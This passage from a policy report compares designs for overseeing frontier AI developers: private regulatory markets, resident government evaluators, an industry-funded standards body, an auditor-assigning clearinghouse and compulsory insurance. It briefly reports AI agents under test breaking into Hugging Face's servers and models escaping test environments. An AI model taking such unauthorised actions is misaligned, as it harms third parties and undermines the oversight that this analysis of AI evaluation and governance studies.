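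Bova and colleagues model a regulatory market with 50 AI companies and 50 private regulators, but recognise that the real numbers could be much lower if the scheme covered only developers of general-purpose AI. They also warn that good regulation may cost more than clients will pay, and ask whether start-up regulators could survive without AI companies buying them. A regulator that had just lost its only client would be easy to buy, since it would have a skilled team and no income. A licensing law would have to forbid developers from owning regulators, and probably also from hiring a regulator's whole team at once.

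### Depending on one client

A regulator with one client goes out of business if that client leaves. If it finds a serious weakness three weeks before a planned release, its staff are under pressure even if the developer makes no threat, because they know the developer's fees pay their salaries. A regulator with two clients is only somewhat better off, since losing one would cost it half its income.

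Accounting rules limit how much an audit firm can depend on one client's fees. Under the international ethics code for accountants, if one listed client provides more than 15 percent of a firm's fees for two years in a row, the firm must have an independent accountant review its audit. After five such years, the firm normally has to resign. Britain's standard sets the limit for listed companies at 10 percent.

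To stay under 15 percent, a regulator whose clients all pay the same fees needs at least seven clients, so three regulators would need at least 21 developers. Under the British limit, they would need at least 30. With five developers, even a single regulator serving all of them would get 20 percent of its income from each, which would break both limits.

Developers also depend on their regulators. A developer must have a regulator to operate lawfully, and switching could delay a release because a new regulator would need time to learn the developer's systems. Journalists and officials would also notice if one of the world's five leading developers dismissed its regulator after a bad report. These restraints discourage switching, but a developer can switch between releases and say that its new regulator is cheaper or quicker.

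### Terms that evaluators already accept

There is some evidence from 2026 of how a few large developers treat outside evaluators. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, the American nonprofit evaluator, to examine the agents' behaviour.

The terms appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, partly to give them a fuller set of transcripts after they pointed out gaps. METR took no payment, as usual, but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, notes that METR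 did the analysis with a model from the same family as those in the attack.

OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered. Earlier incidents during training, the company's own inquiry and its plans to prevent a repeat were out of scope. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, and it limited METR to thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

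METR admits in a footnote that its work depends on good relations with AI companies. During the investigation, its staff knew they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and this affected their decisions on drafting, editing and redaction. METR stands by its claims and conclusions. Although it took no fee, it still felt some pressure because it needed access that only a few companies can give, so forbidding developers to pay their regulators would not remove that pressure.

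In October a dispute broke out over OpenAI's dismissal of three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and that Korbak was METR's technical contact. Korbak, who wrote that talking to METR was his job, says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it dismissed him for the way he communicated with METR.

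Wang gives a different reason for her own dismissal. She says OpenAI accused her of reading an executive's email, although the company had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It has given no public details and did not link the dismissals to METR when Forlini asked. The published evidence isn't enough to show who is right.

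An evaluator gets much of its information from a few employees at each developer. If those employees think that talking to outsiders could cost them their jobs, they will be more careful about what they say, even if their employer never meant to discourage them. A regulator with fifty clients might still hear about the same kind of problem from people at other companies, but a regulator with only one client has no other company to ask.

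In a joint letter, the three researchers also said they feared that OpenAI might use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. OpenAI did not end the relationship. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, an OpenAI document dated 16 November, names METR as one of four organisations whose staff will work inside the company. The others are Apollo Research, the interpretability company Goodfire and the nonprofit laboratory Transluce.

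But OpenAI still sets most of the terms for these assessments. In September it published four areas for outside assessors to cover and seven principles for them to follow, one of which gives OpenAI time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which OpenAI pays for computing but does not pay Transluce a fee. Under the contract, OpenAI also approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on requests for further access.

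Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will disclose which access requests OpenAI refused. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will also receive the complete findings, so some of the people who oversee the company will see them even if its executives object.

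NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many AI safety researchers think the programme falls far short of what OpenAI promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but says it does not meet chief executive Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

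These arrangements are voluntary. H.R. 9925 would stop a developer from deciding what an IVO sees or withholding the IVO's report from the government, but the developer could still choose a different IVO next time.

### Arthur Andersen and the four firms that remain

A thin market also makes it harder for the government to revoke a licence. Suppose three regulators serve five developers, and one with two clients loses its licence. Those two developers have to stop releasing models or move to one of the remaining regulators. A second revocation would leave only one regulator. Officials who expect this will be reluctant to revoke the first licence, and the regulators will know that.

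Company auditing is concentrated in a few large firms even though it has thousands of clients. Eight international firms dominated the market in the 1980s, and mergers had reduced them to five by 1998. One of the five, Arthur Andersen, audited the energy company Enron, which collapsed in December 2001 after hiding its debts. Prosecutors charged Andersen with obstruction of justice in March 2002 because its staff had destroyed Enron documents, and its clients began to leave before the trial. A jury convicted the firm in June, and it stopped auditing public companies at the end of August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then little of the firm was left.

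The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2003 that the remaining four firms audited 78 percent of American public companies, which accounted for 99 percent of public company sales. Two years later one of the four, KPMG, admitted that it had helped clients evade tax through fraudulent shelters. Prosecutors agreed to defer the case in return for $456 million and outside monitoring. Many observers thought the prosecutors held back partly because a conviction could have left only three large firms.

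Andersen's clients found new auditors within months, which somewhat favours the scheme. The other firms followed the same accounting and auditing standards, so they could take over a client's books without starting from scratch. But Hadfield and Clark want private regulators to compete on methods, so each would have its own. A frontier AI developer that had to switch regulators quickly would therefore find it much harder than Andersen's clients did.

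The Enron case also shows that limiting the share of revenue a firm gets from one client can fail to prevent dependence on that client. Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other work besides the audit. That was less than 1 percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, far below any such limit. But Enron was the Houston office's most important client, and the partners there had a great deal to lose. In a large private regulator, the team that handled its one frontier developer could be dependent in the same way.

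### Licences in many countries

Hadfield and Clark expect a global market to support more regulators and make a monopoly less likely. That reasoning holds when each country has its own developers. But frontier developers already sell worldwide, and OpenAI is one client whether its regulator is licensed in one country or thirty.

Governments could still avoid higher costs by licensing the same regulators. If four governments each insisted on three regulators of their own, the twelve would need $360 million a year, or $72 million from each of the five developers. If all four licensed the same three, the total would stay at $90 million.

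France's Mistral and the leading Chinese developers could also become clients. But a Chinese developer is unlikely to open its most advanced systems to a regulator that also works for OpenAI and answers to the US government, and American companies would be just as wary of a regulator licensed by the Chinese government. The remedy keeps competition, but it would probably add only a handful of clients to the frontier market.

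### Pooling frontier work with other AI regulation

A private regulator could also serve the much larger number of companies that use AI in their products. If a frontier developer pays it $18 million, the regulator needs a total income of $120 million to keep that client at 15 percent of its income. It would have to earn the other $102 million from other clients, for example 204 companies paying $500,000 each.

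Existing testing companies could do this most easily. UL Solutions had revenue of about $2.9 billion in 2024, so an $18 million client would account for well under 1 percent of it. Banks and hospitals that use a frontier model might also tell the regulator about faults that the developer had missed or kept quiet about.

The skills overlap only partly. Checking whether a hiring tool treats applicants fairly is poor preparation for testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting and consortia when one auditor lacks the necessary range of expertise. A large testing company could hold the licence and hire a specialist such as METR or Apollo Research for the frontier work. The specialist might then depend on the testing company instead of the developer, which would be an improvement if the testing company wants to keep its licence for its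 other work.

Pooling is the most promising of the remedies that preserve competition. But it favours large established companies over the start-ups that Hadfield and Clark hope to see, and it needs a law that requires AI deployers as well as frontier developers to buy regulatory services. No American law requires this yet.

### Caps on market share and rules on switching

A cap on market share would stop the drift towards one regulator, but with five developers it would also stop most competition. Suppose there are three regulators, each allowed at most two clients, and the developers are split two, two and one. The developer with a regulator to itself can't leave, because the other two regulators are full. The other four developers can move only to the third regulator, which has room for one of them. A regulator that invents a much better test can win at most one new client, and only if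 it doesn't already have two.

The cap would make the smallest regulator more independent, because its client could not switch to another regulator. But that benefit would come from ending the competition that was supposed to produce better tools. With fifty developers and a cap of 40 percent, a regulator could grow to 20 clients, leaving developers plenty of room to switch.

Hadfield and Clark also suggest rules that make it easier to switch regulators. In a large market, these rules help developers leave an expensive or incompetent regulator without giving any one developer much power over it. At the frontier, where there are few developers, the same rules would give a developer more power over its regulator at the worst time, just after the regulator has found a problem.

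Governments could instead make switching regulators more visible. When an American public company changes its auditor, it must disclose any significant disagreements with the old one from the last two financial years and the period since, and the old auditor must state publicly whether it agrees with the company's account. An AI regulator could likewise send the licensing authority its unresolved findings and its explanation of why the client left. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement that prevent companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, though waiting periods are harder to impose when so few people can do the work.

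A stricter rule would fix each contract for several years, with an early exit only if the authority agreed. The regulator could then report unfavorable findings without losing its income the next month. Regulators would still compete at the end of each term, when the developer could choose again, but the current regulator might grow more lenient as renewal approached.

### Regulators assigned by government

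The authority could choose each developer's regulator itself. A developer could no longer look for a lenient regulator or threaten to leave a strict one, and a regulator with one client would lose that client only if the authority reassigned it.

The best evidence comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, which the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published in 2013. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was really above it. The researchers randomly chose a group of factories, assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a common pool, and checked a sample of their readings. Those auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then cut their pollution.

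The experiment changed the assignment, the payment and the checking together, so it can't show how much assignment achieved by itself. Another limitation is that the auditors were measuring smoke and wastewater, which a second team could easily remeasure. But the experiment covered hundreds of factories and found a large improvement from changing the auditors' incentives without changing their skills.

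If the authority assigned regulators to developers, regulators would no longer compete for clients. They could still compete for work from the authority, which might assign more to those that found more planted weaknesses in test models. That would reward better methods more directly than developers' choices do. But the authority would then be the only real customer, so it would have to judge quality well and resist favouring a regulator whose findings suit the government. This arrangement is closer to public procurement than to the market Hadfield and Clark propose, in which developers can choose and switch regulators.

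### Where there are enough clients

Regulatory markets need enough companies to sustain competition among regulators, and many uses of AI easily meet that condition. The United States has more than 4,000 insured banks and far more employers that could use hiring software. In 2019 NIST tested facial recognition programs from 99 developers. If those developers were divided evenly among the seven regulators in Hadfield and Clark's example, each regulator would have about 14 clients, and no client would provide much more than 7 percent of its income.

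Self-driving cars fall in between. In 2025 about thirty companies held permits to test them on California's roads with a safety driver, but only three held permits to deploy them. Three independent regulators could just about survive on thirty clients but not on three, so the market for regulators might be competitive while companies are experimenting and become thin once a few of them succeed.

For frontier AI, the premise fails at the threshold where H.R. 9925 requires an IVO. Six or seven developers can afford three regulators, but they are too few for any of those regulators to stay independent or for a government to close one without hesitation. Pooling could broaden the regulators' income, and shared licences would stop the costs from multiplying. If neither is available, a government must choose between assigning regulators itself and accepting that each developer will have considerable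 power over its own regulator.

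## How other remedies for the expertise gap compare

A government that can't make a market in private regulators work has other ways to get technical expertise. It can hire its own examiners, supervise a single industry-funded testing body, assign accredited auditors to developers, or require developers to buy insurance. The case for regulatory markets depends on how they compare with these designs in where the experts come from, who pays them, how quickly the requirements can change, and how much government still has to know.

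### Government examiners inside the companies

The SAFE AI Act would have public employees work where most of the knowledge is. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of it in November 2026. According to Hashim and colleagues, government evaluators would test each model before its developer released it or used it internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards. The federal testing centre could also limit how fast a developer's models gained capabilities and require a stated level of human oversight.

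In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from her office, Rep. Sara Jacobs argues that AI companies now write their own rules while their models break out of test environments. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups had made a similar argument to Senate leaders in September. They asked Congress to let government, instead of AI companies, set binding safety standards. They also wanted independent audits but did not insist that public employees carry them out.

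*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that because frontier AI has roughly five leading developers, government could assess their models faster and more independently than private assessors who would first have to set up in business. The institute also warns that compulsory testing works only as well as the tester's capacity allows. If developers may release a model whenever the federal centre misses its deadline, an understaffed centre will delay few releases.

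*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) also proposes putting examiners inside AI companies, modeled on the oversight of large banks and nuclear power plants. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at each operating plant. They have an office on the site, observe maintenance and tests, and read the operator's internal reports of faults. The commission moves them after at most seven years so that they don't grow too close to the operator. It recovers nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates.

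Resident inspectors can still miss a serious danger. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a pineapple in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold in the pressure. The US Government Accountability Office concluded in 2004 that inspectors had not known about some of the signs and had failed to recognise the importance of others.

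Bank examiners have faced a similar problem. In 2012 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, had about 65 examiners inside JPMorgan Chase when the bank's London traders lost more than $6 billion. Examiners inside a company can see a great deal, but they still need to know which of thousands of documents matter.

Resident evaluators would nevertheless learn how developers train their models, which Britain's AI Security Institute knows little about. An evaluator with a desk at a developer could follow a training run, examine a model that only employees use, and talk to the people who built it. The law would guarantee access, so the evaluator, unlike METR, would not have to stay on good terms with the company to be invited back.

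Rotating evaluators would be harder than in the nuclear industry, which has more than fifty sites. An evaluator who spent two years at each of three frontier developers would know many of the industry's secrets, so each developer would have reason to fear that person and to offer them a job. A waiting period before evaluators could join a developer would help but would make the evaluator's job less attractive.

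### Paying them enough

Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer did not mention special pay when they announced the outline, though Congress has a precedent for it. Since 1989 the federal bank regulators have set their own pay scales outside the civil service system. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency is also funded by fees from banks, so it does not need an annual appropriation. An AI regulator with the same powers could offer higher salaries than the British institute does and would depend less on continued support in Congress.

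If such a regulator employed 100 specialists and spent $1 million a year on each, including benefits, computing and offices, it would cost $100 million a year, or about $16.7 million for each of six developers. The spending per specialist would be almost three times IFP's estimate for an ordinary federal specialist, but a developer with $5 billion in revenue would pay only a third of 1 percent of it. Frontier developers could therefore afford to fund such a regulator, and whether to make them do so is a political choice. Its pay still would not match what the laboratories offer their top researchers.

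Hadfield and Clark doubt that public bodies take enough risks to innovate, and better pay would not resolve that doubt. The British institute's testing tools weaken it, but a regulator that had built one test for deception would have an institutional interest in defending that test. A public regulator could fund outside teams to attack its own tests, but this would work only if its funding were not cut when those teams embarrassed it by succeeding.

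Once evaluators started work, they could revise their tests quickly if Congress did not require full rulemaking for every change. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, or in July 2028 if the bill were signed in January 2027. That is slow, but licensing a new class of private regulators would probably take at least as long.

### A single body that the industry pays for

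Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a different kind of tester on 14 July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The United States would set up a standards body under federal oversight, with independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers on its board. Industry would provide most of the money so that the body could pay for top specialists and large-scale testing. Google DeepMind would help fund the body and be among the companies it tests.

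The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above a threshold on them would count as frontier-class. Developers would submit these models up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories to test them for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattack and biology, and for attempts to deceive people or evade safeguards. At first, companies would take part voluntarily. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States.

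Hassabis wants the body to revise its tests perhaps every quarter and to write some of them without the developers' help, so that nobody can train a model to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he hoped to have it running before the end of the year and said other laboratory leaders broadly agreed. But Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts his plan with that of Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who wanted a federal agency that could block releases from its first day.

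His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes it as a private nonprofit, funded by its members' fees, that writes and enforces rules, licenses securities professionals and looks for market manipulation. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it. Brokers that deal with the public normally have to belong, so they can't choose a more lenient regulator instead.

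The idea has some clear advantages over a regulatory market at the frontier. One body can serve five developers without competing for their business, and the developers share the cost of one set of tools instead of several. Developers could not threaten to leave for a competitor, but together they would still provide most of the money and much of the technical knowledge.

FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, few of which matter much to its income, while an AI body would depend on a handful of firms. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026), Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare that dependence with the credit rating agencies' reliance on payments from bond issuers before the 2008 crisis. They note that public members outnumber industry members on FINRA's board, but conflicts of interest among them can still shift its priorities, a problem known as "composition drift".

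Nguyen and colleagues propose that AI companies pay for shared testing tools, but not for the work of deciding what "safe" means. Institutions such as RAND, a research organisation with experience of classified work, would evaluate the models. Any agreement would commit a developer to several years of both funding and access, so that it could not quietly withdraw either. The plan addresses the worry about independence fairly well, but defining "safe" requires the hardest judgements and would need public or charitable money.

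FINRA, the industry-funded American regulator, has a mixed record as a supervisor. In 2009 a committee of its board found that it had missed Allen Stanford's sale of $7 billion of worthless certificates of deposit despite credible warnings from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005. The SEC did no better. Its inspector general reported in 2010 that examiners in its Fort Worth office had suspected a Ponzi scheme since 1997. The case gives little reason to prefer either public or industry-funded regulators, but it shows that one can fail to correct the other's mistakes.

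Supervision may also slow the body down. US law allows the SEC up to 240 days to decide on a contested change to FINRA's rules, though minor changes take effect at once. If an AI body needed similar approval for every new test, a quarterly revision could take eight months. Government could approve the general goals and leave the tests to the body, as Hadfield and Clark suggest for private regulators, but officials would then have to judge, after a new test took effect, whether it was weaker than the one it replaced.

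The federal oversight Hassabis proposes would answer much of Hadfield and Clark's democratic objection to industry bodies if the government set the level of acceptable risk. It would not answer their other objection, that a body without rivals has little reason to keep improving. To drive improvement, Hassabis relies on the industry's wish for credible tests and on a well-paid staff, while Hadfield and Clark rely on regulators' chance to win clients from competitors. With five developers, that chance is small, so the two designs may not differ much in practice.

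### A clearinghouse that assigns auditors

A government could keep several private assessors but not let developers choose among them. In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from AI companies that opted in, and assign an auditor to each audit. Auditors would then have no reason to please developers to win repeat work.

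Garcia and Siegel Singh chose this design partly because they think federal agencies have become less able to do neutral technical work. They cite the Supreme Court cases *Loper Bright*, which told courts to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, and *Slaughter*, which concerned the president's power to dismiss members of independent commissions. They propose that private experts do the audits and a public body oversee them. But the clearinghouse would be federal, and an administration that wanted a lenient audit could pressure the officials who assign auditors. Random assignment among qualified auditors would make this harder.

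The Gujarat experiment with assigned pollution auditors is good evidence for the basic idea, but it also relied on rechecking, so the clearinghouse would need people who could repeat a sample of AI tests. Factories in the experiment could not refuse the new system and go back to their old auditors, whereas developers could stay out of an opt-in scheme, and those with the most to hide would have the most reason to do so.

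In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for a similar scheme, an amendment by Senator Al Franken to create a board that would assign credit rating agencies to issuers of complex securities. The final law replaced the board with a study, which the SEC published in 2012. The SEC never set up an assignment system. Passing a scheme that takes choice away from powerful buyers may therefore be harder than designing one.

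Assigned auditors would compete for accreditation and future assignments. Competing for clients would give them a stronger incentive to do good work if clients wanted it, but would reward leniency if clients wanted that instead. Assigned auditors could revise their methods as quickly as private regulators do, but the clearinghouse would need to know which auditor suited which model. An auditor good at testing whether a chatbot gives dangerous chemical advice may know little about AI agents that hide their actions.

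### Compulsory insurance

Weil objects that independent verification organisations (IVOs) would be working for the developers that chose them. He would require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that approved a dangerous developer would have to pay the claims from its own capital, whereas a careless IVO would lose at most its fees, its licence and its reputation.

An insurer can influence its client by making cover conditional on a safety standard, charging more for risky practices, inspecting or monitoring the company, and refusing a claim if the company broke the contract. Trout argues that even crude pricing helps. Premiums based only on a developer's size and how widely people use its models still rise with its activity, though they don't reward it for being careful.

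There is good evidence that insurers can make frequent accidents less common. Trout points to American laws of the 1910s that made employers liable for injuries at work. Insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Machinery also improved over those years, so insurers weren't responsible for the whole decline, but they had thousands of injuries from which to learn what worked.

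Insurers have much less information to work with on frontier AI. CSIS considers their limited view of clients' systems the most fundamental problem. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that the insurer Mosaic regards AI as too much of a "black box" to establish who is liable. Insurers could hire red teams, but this would give existing experts a stronger incentive to be strict without creating more of them.

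The size of the losses is a bigger obstacle. Suppose a developer has $300 million of cover, about as much as OpenAI can reportedly buy. Each year it runs a 1 percent risk of an accident that does $10 billion of damage, roughly what the NotPetya cyberattack cost the world in 2017.

| | Before a safety measure | After it halves the risk | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of the accident | 1 percent | 0.5 percent | |
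| Expected harm per year | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| Fair premium for $300 million of cover | $3 million | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |

The safety measure prevents $50 million of expected harm a year, but it cuts the premium by only $1.5 million. A developer that looked only at its premium would reject the measure if it cost $5 million. A company as rich as Google might still buy it to avoid having to pay the $9.7 billion that insurance wouldn't cover, but that incentive comes from liability law and would exist without insurance. A smaller developer would go bankrupt before paying that much. No company or insurer could pay for harm on the scale of the coronavirus pandemic, which Trout says cost the United States about $16 trillion.

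An insurer may also collect premiums and simply hope that no claim comes. If the yearly risk of a claim is 1 percent, a careless insurer has about a 90 percent chance of going ten years without one, and by then its managers may have collected their bonuses and left. Before 2008 the American insurance group AIG was careless even though its own capital was at stake. It sold protection against defaults on mortgage securities that had hardly ever defaulted, and when they failed together, the government had to commit about $182 billion to rescue the company.

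Some supporters would cover the largest losses with catastrophe bonds, which investors already buy for hurricanes and earthquakes. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* explains that investors would put money into a separate legal entity and receive regular payments from the developer, but lose some or all of their money if a defined catastrophe occurred. A government could require a minimum amount of these bonds before licensing a developer. Somebody would have to define the catastrophe precisely enough for a contract, and investors would want expert advice on how likely it was.

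Government could also be the insurer. Trout (2024) proposed a compulsory programme in which developers of models above a certain size would pay government a fee based on their risk. Government would then have to estimate that risk itself, which requires the expertise that insurance was supposed to let it do without. Trout also accepts that governments could not pay for a disaster that threatened humanity's existence.

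The mutual insurer that Trout prefers has a precedent in Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, through which American nuclear operators cover some of each other's risks. A mutual insurer's inspectors understand the industry, and its members pay for each other's mistakes. But nuclear utilities mostly sold electricity in separate territories, while OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers and would be reluctant to let a body run by their rivals examine their models. If AI developers would not form a mutual, Trout suggests that government could force insurers to offer cover together through a joint company.

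Of these designs, insurance requires the least technical knowledge from government, as long as private insurers are willing to provide cover. Officials would need to decide how much cover to require, check that insurers could pay, and settle who is liable. Courts would have the harder task of deciding whether a particular model helped cause an epidemic or a cyberattack. Compulsory insurance looks most useful for AI harms that are too big for a start-up to pay for but small enough for an insurer to survive.

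### The designs side by side

All of these designs draw on the same few specialists, and all can require developers to pay. They differ most in who can dismiss the specialists and who suffers when they make a mistake. A private regulator in a market with few clients can lose its income if it displeases one of them. A president can fire a public examiner, and an industry body can become too close to the whole industry.

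Claims about speed are mostly conjecture for all five designs. Nobody has run a compulsory testing regime for frontier models long enough to compare the designs, and the rules about approving changes would probably matter more than who employed the testers. The evidence is better on assignment, from a controlled experiment in Gujarat, and on basic testing ability, from the British institute's record. There is still no direct evidence for Hadfield and Clark's distinctive prediction that competition for clients would produce better oversight of the gravest risks.

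A government could also combine designs by putting resident evaluators in the largest developers, assigning private red teams to retest their models, and requiring insurance for ordinary losses. This would cost more than any single scheme, but the government would no longer rely on the evaluators to find their own mistakes.

| Design | Source of expertise | Who pays | How fast requirements can change | What government must know | Evidence and conjecture |
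|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory market | Competing private regulators | Developers, through contracts | At any time, within the licence | Whether each regulator's methods work | Older certifiers made products and ships safer; better invention at the frontier is conjecture |
| Public regulator | Government specialists on special pay | Taxpayers, or fees on developers | Quickly, if the law leaves tests to the regulator | How to test the models itself | Britain has built a capable testing team; keeping one on higher pay is conjecture |
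| Single industry-funded body | Its own staff, with national laboratories | Mostly developers | Every quarter, in Hassabis's plan | Whether the body's tests are strict enough | FINRA shows that fees can support a regulator with thousands of members; independence with five is conjecture |
| Clearinghouse | Accredited private auditors | Developers that opt in | At any time for auditors' methods | Which auditors are competent, and for which models | Assignment, fixed pay and rechecking worked together in Gujarat; success with an opt-in scheme is conjecture |
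| Compulsory insurance | Insurers and the testers they hire | Developers, through premiums | At renewal, or sooner with continuous monitoring | How much cover to require, who is liable, and whether insurers can pay | Insurers helped to reduce frequent workplace injuries; control of AI catastrophes is conjecture |
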